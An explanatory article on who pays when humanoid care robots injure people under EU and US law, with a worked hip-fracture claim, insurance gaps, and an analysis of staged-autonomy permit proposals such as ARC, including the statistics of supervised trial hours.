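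National law governs most fault claims. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, so the resident would normally sue the care home rather than the nurse. The European Union has rewritten its rules on product claims with software in mind.

### Software, updates and learning in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older robots stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

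The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. Its recitals, explanatory passages that guide courts, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a robot is liable for its defects.

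A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, so a robot for care homes has to be safe around people who are frail or confused. A warning label cannot make an otherwise defective robot safe.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send updates, which covers almost any connected humanoid. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But if a care home fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer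 is not liable for harm caused by the missing update.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A robot maker could hardly use this defence for the general unpredictability of foundation models, which is well known, but it might use it for one very unusual failure. States may exclude the defence, and Finland will continue to do so.

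If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters because most humanoids come from China. Compensation covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A breach of privacy or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under this directive, though other laws may cover it.

### Help with proving a defect

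The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form she can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document, but secrecy does not automatically justify withholding evidence.

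A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. This includes lacking a means of recording data that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

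Another presumption covers complex technology. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, the injured person only has to show that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case difficult. The company can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires robots to keep data on safety-related decisions for only one year. A company that has lawfully deleted the data has nothing left to disclose, and the court may not hold this against it. Her family should therefore ask for the records in writing soon after the accident.

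### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states must adopt matching national laws by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Covington (2025), another law firm, reported the same three adoptions in its August 2026 update.

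Germany has since joined them. Its parliament was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed. It applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). At least four states are now ready, and others may have finished during the autumn. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured resident generally cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because a directive binds states.

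National laws will also differ slightly. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption for complex technology easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people bring fault claims by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Without it, EU law makes it easier for a resident to prove a claim against the robot's manufacturer, but not against a careless care home or remote operator.

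### The three kinds of defect in American law

American product liability is mostly state law and recognises three kinds of defect. Ian Stewart, a lawyer who handles such cases, argues in an article for the insurance-claims association CLM that all three apply to home robots but none fits well.

A *design defect* makes every robot of that model unreasonably dangerous. Many states expect the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Stewart asks what counts as the "design" when a robot's neural network changes after purchase. Even if the network stays fixed, the injured person would have to show that different training would have prevented the accident without causing others. Usually only the manufacturer has the data and computing power to test that.

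A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw that makes one unit differ from what the manufacturer intended, such as a cracked finger joint. Copies of the same network are identical, so a robot that lets go of someone because of its training still matches its design. A manufacturing defect claim therefore suits broken hardware much better than learned behaviour.

Stewart considers *failure to warn* the most immediately usable claim. He says 1X's NEO does about 60% to 70% of its work autonomously and relies on remote operators for the rest, and he asks whether buyers understand this. But a company generally has to warn only about risks that it knew or should have known about, which may not include some of the robot's learned behaviour. A warning that the robot "may behave unexpectedly" would be true but would not tell a nurse what to do. The injured person must also show that a better warning would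 have prevented the accident.

American law does let her demand extensive evidence before trial, and in many states a jury may infer a defect from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without one. Stewart expects the first serious case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with fights over secret data and arguments that the user failed to supervise.

### Why humanoids make fault harder to find

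Three features of humanoids make it harder to tell whose carelessness, if anyone's, caused an injury. A humanlike body invites trust and can make an injury feel like a betrayal. Learned software can act in ways that its developers did not predict and cannot explain. People and software also share control, so the same movement could result from a nurse's instruction, a remote operator's command or the model's own output.

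Existing law works fairly well when a careless operator or an ordinary coding error causes the harm. It works less well when human and machine errors combine, when a fault arises in training, or when software harms one person to spare another. For example, a falling robot might twist away from the resident it is holding and land on a visitor. Its software might have time to choose whom to protect, which a person who stumbled would not.

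One proposed test for a software malfunction is whether a reasonable person controlling the robot would have avoided the accident. The test is familiar to courts and gives a clear answer when a robot drops someone, because a competent carer would have held on. But it is too lenient when a robot should do better than a person, such as by using a sensor in its back to notice a resident behind it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For humanoids, this is usually the manufacturer. Users know little about the software and owners cannot redesign it, whereas the manufacturer can correct every robot at once and spread the cost through its prices. Some who accept this reasoning still oppose strict liability (liability without fault), fearing it would discourage development. They would give a full or partial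 defence to manufacturers that meet approved technical standards. Such a defence would be premature for a walking care robot, since no published safety standard has specific rules for one falling on a resident.

*When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026), an analysis from the Belgian university KU Leuven, starts from a viral video of June 2026, apparently of the kick in Urumqi. Nisevic and Ge argue that people should ask why the robot was able to hurt a child before they ask who should pay. That means asking whether the robot could perceive the child, whether its safety limits were right and whether anyone was really in control. They also suggest that regulators may need to assess the whole robot instead of the AI model alone, because a failure in one company's module can spread to another's.

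They are right about prevention, but the reason the robot could hurt the child also largely determines who should pay, so the two questions are closer than they suggest. If a robot meant to perform near spectators could not detect a child, that is strong evidence of a defect. If somebody had switched off its detection for the show, that is evidence that this person was at fault.

### One claim from start to finish

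Suppose a care home in an EU state that has adopted the directive buys a humanoid in March 2027. Its Chinese manufacturer sells it to help people stand up. The robot uses another company's foundation model, and a remote operator can take over when the robot sends a request for help. One morning the robot's hands open while an 82-year-old resident is halfway out of her chair. She falls and breaks her hip.

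Her strongest claim is against the **manufacturer**. Helping people stand is the robot's declared use, so letting go without a command looks like an obvious malfunction, and the court should presume a defect. It should also presume the causal link, because a broken hip is a typical result of being dropped. If the task legally counts as lifting, she could also cite the machinery rule that a load must not fall freely. The manufacturer might reply that she pulled herself free. The grip-force and joint data would settle this, because resistance rises when someone pulls the hand open but not when it opens on command. Even if she did pull away, frightened residents foreseeably do so, and the design should allow for it.

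**The model developer** is liable if its model was a defective component that made the robot defective. To check this, an expert would need the exact model version and the recorded inputs, and could then rerun the model to see whether it outputs a command to open the hands. If it outputs a command to hold, the fault probably lies elsewhere in the robot. The developer may argue that the manufacturer's design caused the problem, particularly if the developer had forbidden safety-critical uses, as Google does for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Such a ban cannot remove the resident's rights by contract, but it helps to show that the manufacturer chose the wrong component.

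**The remote operator.** *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), an article by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, states that most humanoids today are remotely operated, so the operator will often matter as a defendant. The claim is based on fault and is normally brought against the operator's employer. The control log would show who was steering when the hands opened, and the video and network delay would show what the operator could see. Training records and the number of robots the operator was handling would show whether the employer had made an operator error likely. If the hands opened because the connection was lost, the claim shifts back to the manufacturer, since a robot that becomes dangerous when it goes offline may be defective.

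The care home is liable if it was careless or broke its care contract. The main evidence would be the robot's instructions, the resident's last mobility assessment, the staff rota and the update history. If the instructions required a carer beside her and the home had sent that carer to another floor, she has a good case. If the home itself had retrained a tray-carrying robot for this task, she could probably also sue the home as the robot's manufacturer.

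| What the evidence shows | Who probably has to pay |
|---|---|
| The model ordered the hands to open | The manufacturer and the model developer |
| The model ordered them to hold, but the hand controller failed | The manufacturer |
| The operator pressed "release" by mistake | The operator's employer, and the manufacturer if a safe design would have blocked the command |
| The robot let go, and the required carer was absent | The manufacturer and the care home |
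| The manufacturer refuses to disclose the records | The manufacturer, unless it can disprove the presumed defect |

Under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage. Suppose she wins €100,000, which the manufacturer and model developer would ultimately split 60 to 40. If the developer is bankrupt, the manufacturer still owes her the whole sum and covers the developer's €40,000 itself. A mistake by the operator or care home does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from them under national law.

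Hill Dickinson expects contracts to become more important in dividing responsibility between developers, integrators and end users. These contracts can settle who pays in the end, but they cannot limit what a company owes the resident under the directive. Her health insurer may also be able to recover the cost of the operation.

In the United States, her lawyer would probably argue that the robot should have had a mechanical lock to keep its hands closed under her weight, with a manual release for staff. This would be simpler than arguing about why the network opened the hands, because an engineer can build and test the alternative design without access to the training data.

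### A warning from inside Figure

A company's staff may have evidence of a danger long before an accident. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* summarises a former engineer's claim that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull. He sued in November 2025. Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

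The lawsuit is mainly about why he lost his job, so even if he wins, that would not prove the robots are defective. But in an injury case, the injured person's lawyer would want to see any such warning and the force measurements behind it. In the United States, the lawyer could use them to show that a company knew of a danger and failed to warn buyers. In the EU, the injured person does not have to prove what the company knew, but the measurements could help her prove the defect.

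### Should the operator pay even if nobody was careless?

Under strict operator liability, the care home would pay whenever its robot injured someone, even if the robot was not defective and no one had been careless. The European Parliament recommended this in 2020 for high-risk AI, together with compulsory insurance, but the Commission did not propose it. Member states are still free to introduce strict operator liability, because the Product Liability Directive does not affect liability on grounds other than a defect.

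Supporters of strict liability can point to traffic law. In many countries, a car's keeper or driver must compensate an injured pedestrian without proof of carelessness, and Chinese law also treats pedestrians more favourably than other drivers. A care home chooses the robot's tasks and staffing and benefits from its work, while a resident can't realistically investigate a neural network. Strict liability would also cover accidents that the other routes miss. If a resident with poor sight trips over a robot that has correctly stopped in a corridor, there may be no defect and no careless person.

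Opponents reply that a care home can neither inspect nor repair the software. The home might pay for the manufacturer's mistake and then have to sue a company on another continent to recover the money. The risk could also discourage small homes from buying robots. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because using a cart and a hoist instead might be safer.

Strict operator liability makes most sense for public shows, where the rental company decides how close the crowd may stand and bystanders have not agreed to the risk. It would add less in an EU care home, because the manufacturer is already liable without fault for defects. As a reasonable compromise, the home's insurer could pay the resident quickly and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the robot was defective.

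### What insurance covers

That compromise works only if the policy covers the robot. Stewart describes gaps between ordinary policies. A homeowner's policy may cover a visitor's injury but probably not the robot's unauthorised recording of that visitor. A manufacturer's product policy may cover injuries, but it was probably not written for a product that changes after sale. Most cyber policies exclude bodily injury, which is a problem if a hacker makes the robot drop someone. Insurers use the term "silent AI" when a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes such harm.

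A few insurers sell dedicated AI policies or add AI clauses to existing ones, but most companies apparently assume that their present cover is enough. In 2025, several Chinese insurers began offering humanoid policies that cover both damage to the robot and injuries to other people. In the United States, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A care home should therefore ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the robot's learned behaviour, updates and remote control.

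The main reason to make insurance compulsory is that a right to compensation is of little use if the company that owes it is a bankrupt start-up. The directive allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, and it does not require manufacturers to buy insurance.

The main practical objection is that insurers do not know what to charge. Before costs and profit, a fair yearly premium is:

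premium = injuries per hour × hours per year × average claim

The public record of injuries cannot rule out a rate as low as 0.5 or as high as 100 injuries per million hours. For a robot that works 3,000 hours a year, with an average claim of €50,000, the annual premium would be €75 at the lower rate and €15,000 at the higher rate. An insurer facing that range will either charge far too much or refuse to cover the robot.

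States could therefore start by requiring a fixed minimum of insurance cover for robots that lift people or perform near crowds, and let insurers share the early losses through a common pool. In return for cover, insurers could require manufacturers to report operating hours and injuries, and use those figures to set fairer prices.

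## Proposals for granting permission in stages

Several proposals from 2026 would use evidence such as operating hours and injury counts to decide how much a robot may do by itself. The robot would start under close supervision and gain freedom as its record grows. Hospitals already treat trainee doctors this way. According to *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, trainees first observe, then work under direct supervision and eventually practise independently, though a trainee whom colleagues trust in one situation may need close supervision in another.

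### ARC: a permit for one robot, one task and one site

The most detailed proposal is ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), which Eide and Holt published in September 2026. Like Qin and colleagues, they separate what a robot can do from what it may do, and they tie permission to a particular place. Under ARC, a robot needs to get through three layers:

1. **Model tests.** An AI laboratory or benchmark group tests the exact version of the model on ASIMOV-Agentic, Google's safety test for planning models. For a robot that works near residents, ARC proposes a violation rate below 15% before a provisional trial.
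2. **System certification.** An independent body tests the complete robot against CRAB, a set of eight scores for abilities such as correcting mistakes and recognising when not to act.
3. **A permit.** The care home and a named responsible person authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site. The rules for these permits are called LEA, or Levels of Earned Autonomy.

The 15% limit already looks loose beside the 2.1% failure rate of Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a different Google test.

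Eide and Holt illustrate certification with invented scores for a robot that delivers meals. Its weighted average is 857, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below an example minimum of 750. It therefore gets a conditional result and starts under closer supervision. Separate scores are useful here because the average alone would hide this weakness, which matters in a corridor where people often move the furniture.

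The permit sets a level of autonomy on a scale from A0, where a person steers the robot, to A5, where it works without supervision or limits. ARC does not offer permits for A5, because the evidence cannot yet support it. The highest level available also depends on how closely the task involves people.

| Contact with people | Care-home example | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moving laundry through an empty corridor | A4 |
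| Working near people or talking to them | Carrying trays, giving reminders | A4 |
| Physical help | Helping a resident stand | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical action | Giving an injection | A1, with a health professional in charge |

Learning further limits the level a robot can reach, because a robot that learns on the job may behave differently after a month than it did when assessors tested it. A robot with a fixed model, or one that changes only through tested releases, can reach A4. A robot that learns on site can reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2 unless each site controls the changes.

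When something unexpected happens, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. This procedure works if the robot is carrying a tray, but a robot holding a resident halfway out of her chair cannot simply move away.

Under ARC, a near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the robot's permit, and any harm to a vulnerable person cancels it. The 84-year-old's bruise, which most reporting laws would not cover, would therefore cancel the permit. That may be too strict, since staff who rely on the robot would have a reason not to record a bruise or a near miss. ARC would work better if the robot logged these events itself.

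Wybe Labs, the company behind ARC, designed both CRAB and LEA, so it is recommending its own products for two of the three layers. The proposal does not specify who may issue, suspend and audit certificates. Buyers should ask whether Wybe Labs is connected to Wybe, which has a partnership with the robot maker Agibot, according to Humanoid.guide. Wybe's *From 25,000 Vehicles to Humanoid Robotics* describes the company as building "robotic employees". The shared name may be a coincidence, and Wybe's company profile does not mention Wybe Labs.

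### What 400 supervised hours can show

In ARC's care-home example, the meal robot starts at A2, which means supervised work. To move up to A3, where it works by itself under set conditions, it must meet four requirements:

- at least 400 supervised hours on this task at this site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- a score of at least 98% for following the required steps when something goes wrong
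- no unresolved near miss or injury

Eide and Holt acknowledge that they chose these values by judgement and have not validated them. The second requirement allows one intervention in 400 hours. A mediocre robot can meet it by luck, so the true intervention rate may be much higher than the observed one.

A standard calculation shows how much higher. Suppose interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, and a robot would need m of them in an average trial. The chance of seeing no more than one is:

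P(0 or 1) = e^(−m) × (1 + m)

The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%, about 4.74. Dividing by 400 hours gives about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times ARC's limit. A robot that needed one intervention in 400 hours could therefore still need help every 84 hours on average.

If there are no interventions, m is about 3, as in the rule for perfect benchmark scores. To show a true rate below 0.25 per 100 hours, or 0.0025 per hour, the robot would need 3 / 0.0025 = 1,200 hours without an intervention. With one intervention, it would need about 1,900 hours.

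The same formula gives the chance that robots of different quality would meet the requirement in a 400-hour trial.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Average number in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |

ARC's test would fail about a quarter of the robots that exactly meet its standard and pass two in five of those that are twice as bad. If a home could restart the count after each failure, even the worst robot in the table would have about a 25% chance of passing within three attempts.

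These figures are also reliable only if the supervisor counts properly. A low number may mean that the robot worked well, that nobody was paying attention, or that staff blamed a problem on a resident grabbing the robot's arm. Having the robot make harmless mistakes on purpose during the trial would help the home find out which explanation is right.

A 400-hour trial is far too short to assess the risk of serious injury. If none occur in that time, the trial shows only that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours. A robot on duty ten hours a day could still injure someone seriously about every 13 days, which no home would accept. If a home would accept one serious injury in ten years of a robot's duty, or 36,500 hours, it would need about 110,000 hours without one to show with 95% confidence that the robot met that limit. One robot would take 30 years to complete those hours, and 30 robots would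 take a year.

A trial at one site can reveal common local problems, such as a doorway where the robot keeps getting stuck. Evidence about rare injuries has to come from engineering tests and from many homes that use the same hardware and software. A better permit would require pooled evidence for the serious hazards and a shorter trial in the building.

### Plans for hospitals

*Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different sequence, which moves the robot gradually closer to the patient. The robot first learns basic skills in a laboratory, such as grasping and handing over objects. It then has to show that these skills carry over to other settings before it works in a realistic operating room without a patient. Testers measure separately whether the robot understood an instruction and whether it carried it out, which helps to distinguish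 language problems from poor hand control.

Clinical work begins only after that. In stage 1, the robot cleans and prepares the room between operations. In stage 2, it takes on some of the work of the nurses who fetch supplies and hand over instruments. High-risk surgical work stays out of scope. The robot must meet safety thresholds before it advances to each new stage, but the article's main text gives no values for them.

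Kernbach and colleagues suggest using homes and eldercare as a "sandbox" with lower stakes, where robots can gather evidence before they enter the operating room. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the stakes in homes and eldercare can also be high. A resident may be alone with the robot when a fall breaks her hip, whereas a patient in an operating room has a trained team within reach. They cite robots whose success at placing objects rose from 32% to 71% in lower-risk settings, which is real progress, but those robots still failed in nearly three of every ten attempts.

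The third proposal is a six-gate framework for healthcare robots that use foundation models, published in *npj Health Systems*. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the framework's developers want safety checks throughout the robot's life and mandatory encryption, access controls and activity logs. They also want testers to try to trick the model with misleading text, images and audio. This testing matters for any permit based on hours, because 400 hours without incident show little about what an intruder could make the robot do.

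| | ARC | Operating-room plan | Six-gate framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent body certifies the robot. The site and a named person grant the permit | No approving body named | Not known |
| Evidence | Model tests, eight ability scores and supervised hours at the site | Laboratory tests, simulation, a patient-free operating room, then results at each stage | Safety checks, including attempts to trick the model |
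| What triggers withdrawal | Missed targets, a near miss or an injury | No trigger stated. After a malfunction, people take over or the robot returns to a safe state | Not known |
| After a software update | Tests of the new version. No rule on whether the 400 hours start again | No rule stated | Safety checks continue throughout the robot's life |

*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses whether people could undo a failure as the main test, which none of the triggers in the table directly covers. The likely failures should limit how much freedom even a competent robot gets. Staff must be able to notice a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and the possible harm must have a limit. If a task does not meet these conditions, the hospital restricts it, redesigns it or refuses permission.

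Whether staff can reverse an error separates the care-home robot's tasks better than its hours of operation do. Staff can replace a dropped tray, and they can correct a wrong reminder if someone notices before the resident swallows the tablet, but they cannot reverse a broken hip. A two-legged robot that helps people stand would therefore fail the test, however many hours it had worked successfully, unless its design let it hold the resident safely through a loss of power or balance. Liu and Liu illustrate the approach with a robot that repositions patients, but they have not yet tested it in practice.

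### Cost and delay

A small care home may not be able to afford the trial. At an assumed €25 an hour, having a care worker do nothing but watch the robot would cost €10,000 for 400 hours and €30,000 for 1,200 hours. ARC would require a separate permit for each robot and each kind of task. Liu and Liu (2026) propose similar permissions for clinical software in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, and accept that someone still has to evaluate the burden of putting them into practice.

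The manufacturer could bear much of this cost, since it can use the evidence in every later sale. Homes could also share results for the same robot and software, then run a shorter local trial. ARC does not currently provide for this. Its permits depend on hours at the site, which protects residents from a permit based on evidence from an easier building but makes each home pay to gather the same evidence.

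Staged permission also delays some of the benefit. A robot that spends three hours a day on meal rounds would need more than four months to reach 400 hours and more than a year to reach 1,200. The supervised robot still brings residents their lunch during the trial, but the home waits longer to save staff time, because a care worker who is watching a robot cannot help someone else. This is a real drawback in a home short of staff. The delay is easiest to justify for tasks that could seriously hurt someone. A much shorter trial would probably be enough for carrying trays on a stable wheeled base.

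### Records that nobody checks

Under ARC, the care home grants the final permit, although it may already have paid for the robot and want to use it with fewer staff nearby. Completed forms would then be weak evidence that the robot is safe. Eide and Holt propose using a blockchain to show that nobody has altered a certificate, but they acknowledge that this does not show whether the assessor was competent or the test was adequate.

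American vehicle regulation offers a comparison. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that the robotaxi company Zoox applied to the federal regulator and received approval in July 2026, while Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its own Cybercabs and is now under investigation. The regulator is therefore examining the Cybercab after vehicles have been built, when changes are expensive, though the investigation does not show that the Cybercab is dangerous.

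The same regulator can also grant limited exemptions to vehicles that do not meet every standard. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a manufacturer may sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for two or three years if it shows that they are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption serves the public interest. A similar cap on walking care robots would limit the damage from a mistaken approval. For care homes, an inspector or insurer with direct access to the robots' logs could check a random sample of permits, which would cost much less than inspecting every robot.

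### Evidence that expires with each update

Unlike a trainee doctor, a robot can start behaving differently within minutes because of an update. If the 400 hours restarted with every release, a robot that worked ten hours a day and received monthly updates would never finish its trial, because it would work only about 300 hours between updates. At the same pace, the four months between the release and planned retirement of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 would have allowed about 1,200 hours, so a home could have completed the longer trial just as the model was due to be retired.

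If the count of supervised hours never restarted, however, a robot could keep its permit after the software tested for it had been replaced. The best solution is to base the new evidence required on what the update changes. A new balance controller should return the robot to close supervision, but a new voice should not cancel the evidence on walking. Forty robots working ten hours a day could collect 1,200 supervised hours in three days, so a large fleet could recover its permits quickly after an update if the homes shared their results.

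Granting permission in stages is easier when a robot's software consists of separate skills. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes such a system for software agents. Each skill has its own level of autonomy. Raising that level requires evidence and a recorded human decision, but the system lowers it automatically if the skill's quality drops. If a single neural network controls the robot's whole body, an update meant to improve grasping could also affect walking, so the manufacturer would have to repeat many more tests.

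### Has anyone tried it?

Parts of these schemes are in use, but no complete version appears to have governed a humanoid in care. Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in digital replicas of operating rooms before moving them into real ones (Health Data Management, *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them*, 2026), which resembles the simulation stage of the operating-room plan. Nandi describes a robot that clipped and cut independently during gallbladder removal, but the procedure was done on eight pig gallbladders outside the body.

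Few care systems have reached the point where a permit for independent action would matter. In the review by Ragusa and colleagues, only seven of the 93 systems both did more than advise people and had been piloted or tested with real users.

Eide and Holt describe ARC as a proposal for testing and report no pilot. They invited comments on the permit rules until 30 November 2026. They hope to improve the thresholds with data from ROBOWELL, a research programme on robots in residential care in Norway, Denmark and Sweden that runs until 2029. They had not begun talks with the programme when they published.
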